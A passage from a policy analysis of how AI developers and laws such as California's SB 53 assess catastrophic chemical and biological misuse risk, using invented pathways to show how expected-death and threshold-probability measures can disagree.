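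The calculation also excludes smaller events. GovAI puts the chance that an attack would start an epidemic at about 20 per cent and counts deaths only in that case. Dividing its annual chance of an epidemic by 0.2 implies that the annual chance of an attack is about 0.75 per cent without the AI capabilities and about 5 per cent with them. Roughly four in five of those attacks would add nothing to the estimated death toll, even if some killed dozens of people. This simplification is sensible for a study of epidemics, but a study of the chance of *any* serious attack would have to count these smaller attacks.

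GovAI recommends a separate analysis for each scenario, which would produce several estimates to combine. If each analysis is correct, the expected deaths from the different scenarios can be added. But separate analyses could easily miss attackers who switch from one scenario to another.

### When two measures of risk disagree

Much of the dispute is about what an assessment should measure. Suppose there are two independent pathways, X and Y. In a given year, X has a probability of 0.001 and would kill one million people, while Y has a probability of 0.05 and would kill 100. These numbers are invented and do not represent particular weapons.

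Pathway X contributes 1,000 expected deaths (0.001 × 1,000,000), and pathway Y contributes 5 (0.05 × 100). An assessor who left out pathway Y would underestimate expected deaths by only half a per cent.

The chance of an event with more than 50 deaths is very different. With pathway X alone it is 0.1 per cent. With both pathways it is

1 − (0.999 × 0.95) = 0.051

or 5.1 per cent, about 51 times as high. The same omission is therefore trivial by one measure and enormous by the other.

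The table adds an AI model that doubles the probability of one pathway.

| Situation | Expected deaths a year | Chance of an event with more than 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway X only | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Both pathways | 1,005 | 5.1% |
| Both, and a model doubles the probability of X | 2,005 | 5.2% |
| Both, and a model doubles the probability of Y | 1,010 | 10.1% |

An assessor who cared only about expected deaths would see little reason to test pathway Y, while one who cared only about the chance of an event with more than 50 deaths would see little reason to test pathway X. Hersman and Nelson ask for more attention to probable threats, while OpenAI emphasises severity, so better tests alone would not make them agree.

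Measured by expected deaths, the case for concentrating on pathway X is quite robust. X's probability would have to be 200 times lower for the two pathways to contribute equally. The lower end of GovAI's baseline range for expected deaths is about 14 times below the central figure, and an error of that size would still leave X far ahead.

Even so, expected deaths depend almost entirely on the figure of 0.001, which is the hardest number to check. Nobody has observed enough engineered epidemics to estimate their frequency, and decades could pass without evidence that the figure was wrong. Pathway Y would occur about once in 20 years, which gives assessors some chance of comparing their estimates with events. For that reason alone, it seems unwise to spend the whole testing budget on pathway X.

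The two measures can also move in opposite directions when attackers change plans. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone attempts pathway X, and one attempt in ten succeeds, giving the original probability of 0.001. A safeguard then blocks pathway X completely, and anyone who would have tried it turns to pathway Y and succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

Expected deaths fall from 1,005 to about 6, but the chance of an event with more than 50 deaths rises from 5.1 to about 5.8 per cent. The safeguard is still well worth having because it prevents almost all the expected deaths. However, a company that assessed only pathway X would report that it had eliminated the risk, when it had slightly increased the risk of a smaller attack. The increase would probably be smaller in practice, since many people who wanted to start a pandemic might not settle for pathway Y.

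### What counts as catastrophic under the law

The harm threshold in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is much closer in scale to pathway Y than to COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues describe SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as covering risks that materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than one billion dollars in damage.

OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply with SB 53, but its definition is slightly different and requires more than 50 fatalities or one billion dollars in losses from a single incident. Omitting serious injuries could matter for chemical weapons, because the Tokyo attack would fall below a limit of 50 fatalities but might exceed one that also counted serious injuries. Anterola and colleagues are also inconsistent about counting injuries, because their section on biological risk refers only to deaths.

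The companies' voluntary policies focus on larger harms than the legal definition in California's SB 53. GovAI takes "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to mean 100 billion dollars in damage, a hundred times the financial threshold in SB 53. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents. An event with 100 deaths would therefore be catastrophic under California law but probably not under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic acknowledges this difference and says it never meant the policy to cover every obligation.

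If more than 50 deaths is enough for severe harm under OpenAI's framework, pathways X and Y both qualify, and the greater severity of X can't by itself justify testing it instead of Y. OpenAI says it considers the probability of harm as well as its scale, and that it estimates both for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the framework doesn't give the estimates. Without them, readers can't judge whether a chemical attack is unlikely enough to justify putting biological tests first.

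The framework is also OpenAI's public summary of how it complies with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI says it develops risk scenarios and threat models, then tests the specific threats they identify. Its account of this process doesn't give the number of scenarios or describe any search for alternatives to them.

Two of OpenAI's existing practices could help account for substitutes outside its scenarios. First, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or techniques may draw out more ability later. The same caution applies to untested routes. Second, OpenAI records the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might no longer hold. It could include the condition that a model gives substantial help with a chemical pathway outside its scenarios,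 and could publish this without naming the pathway.
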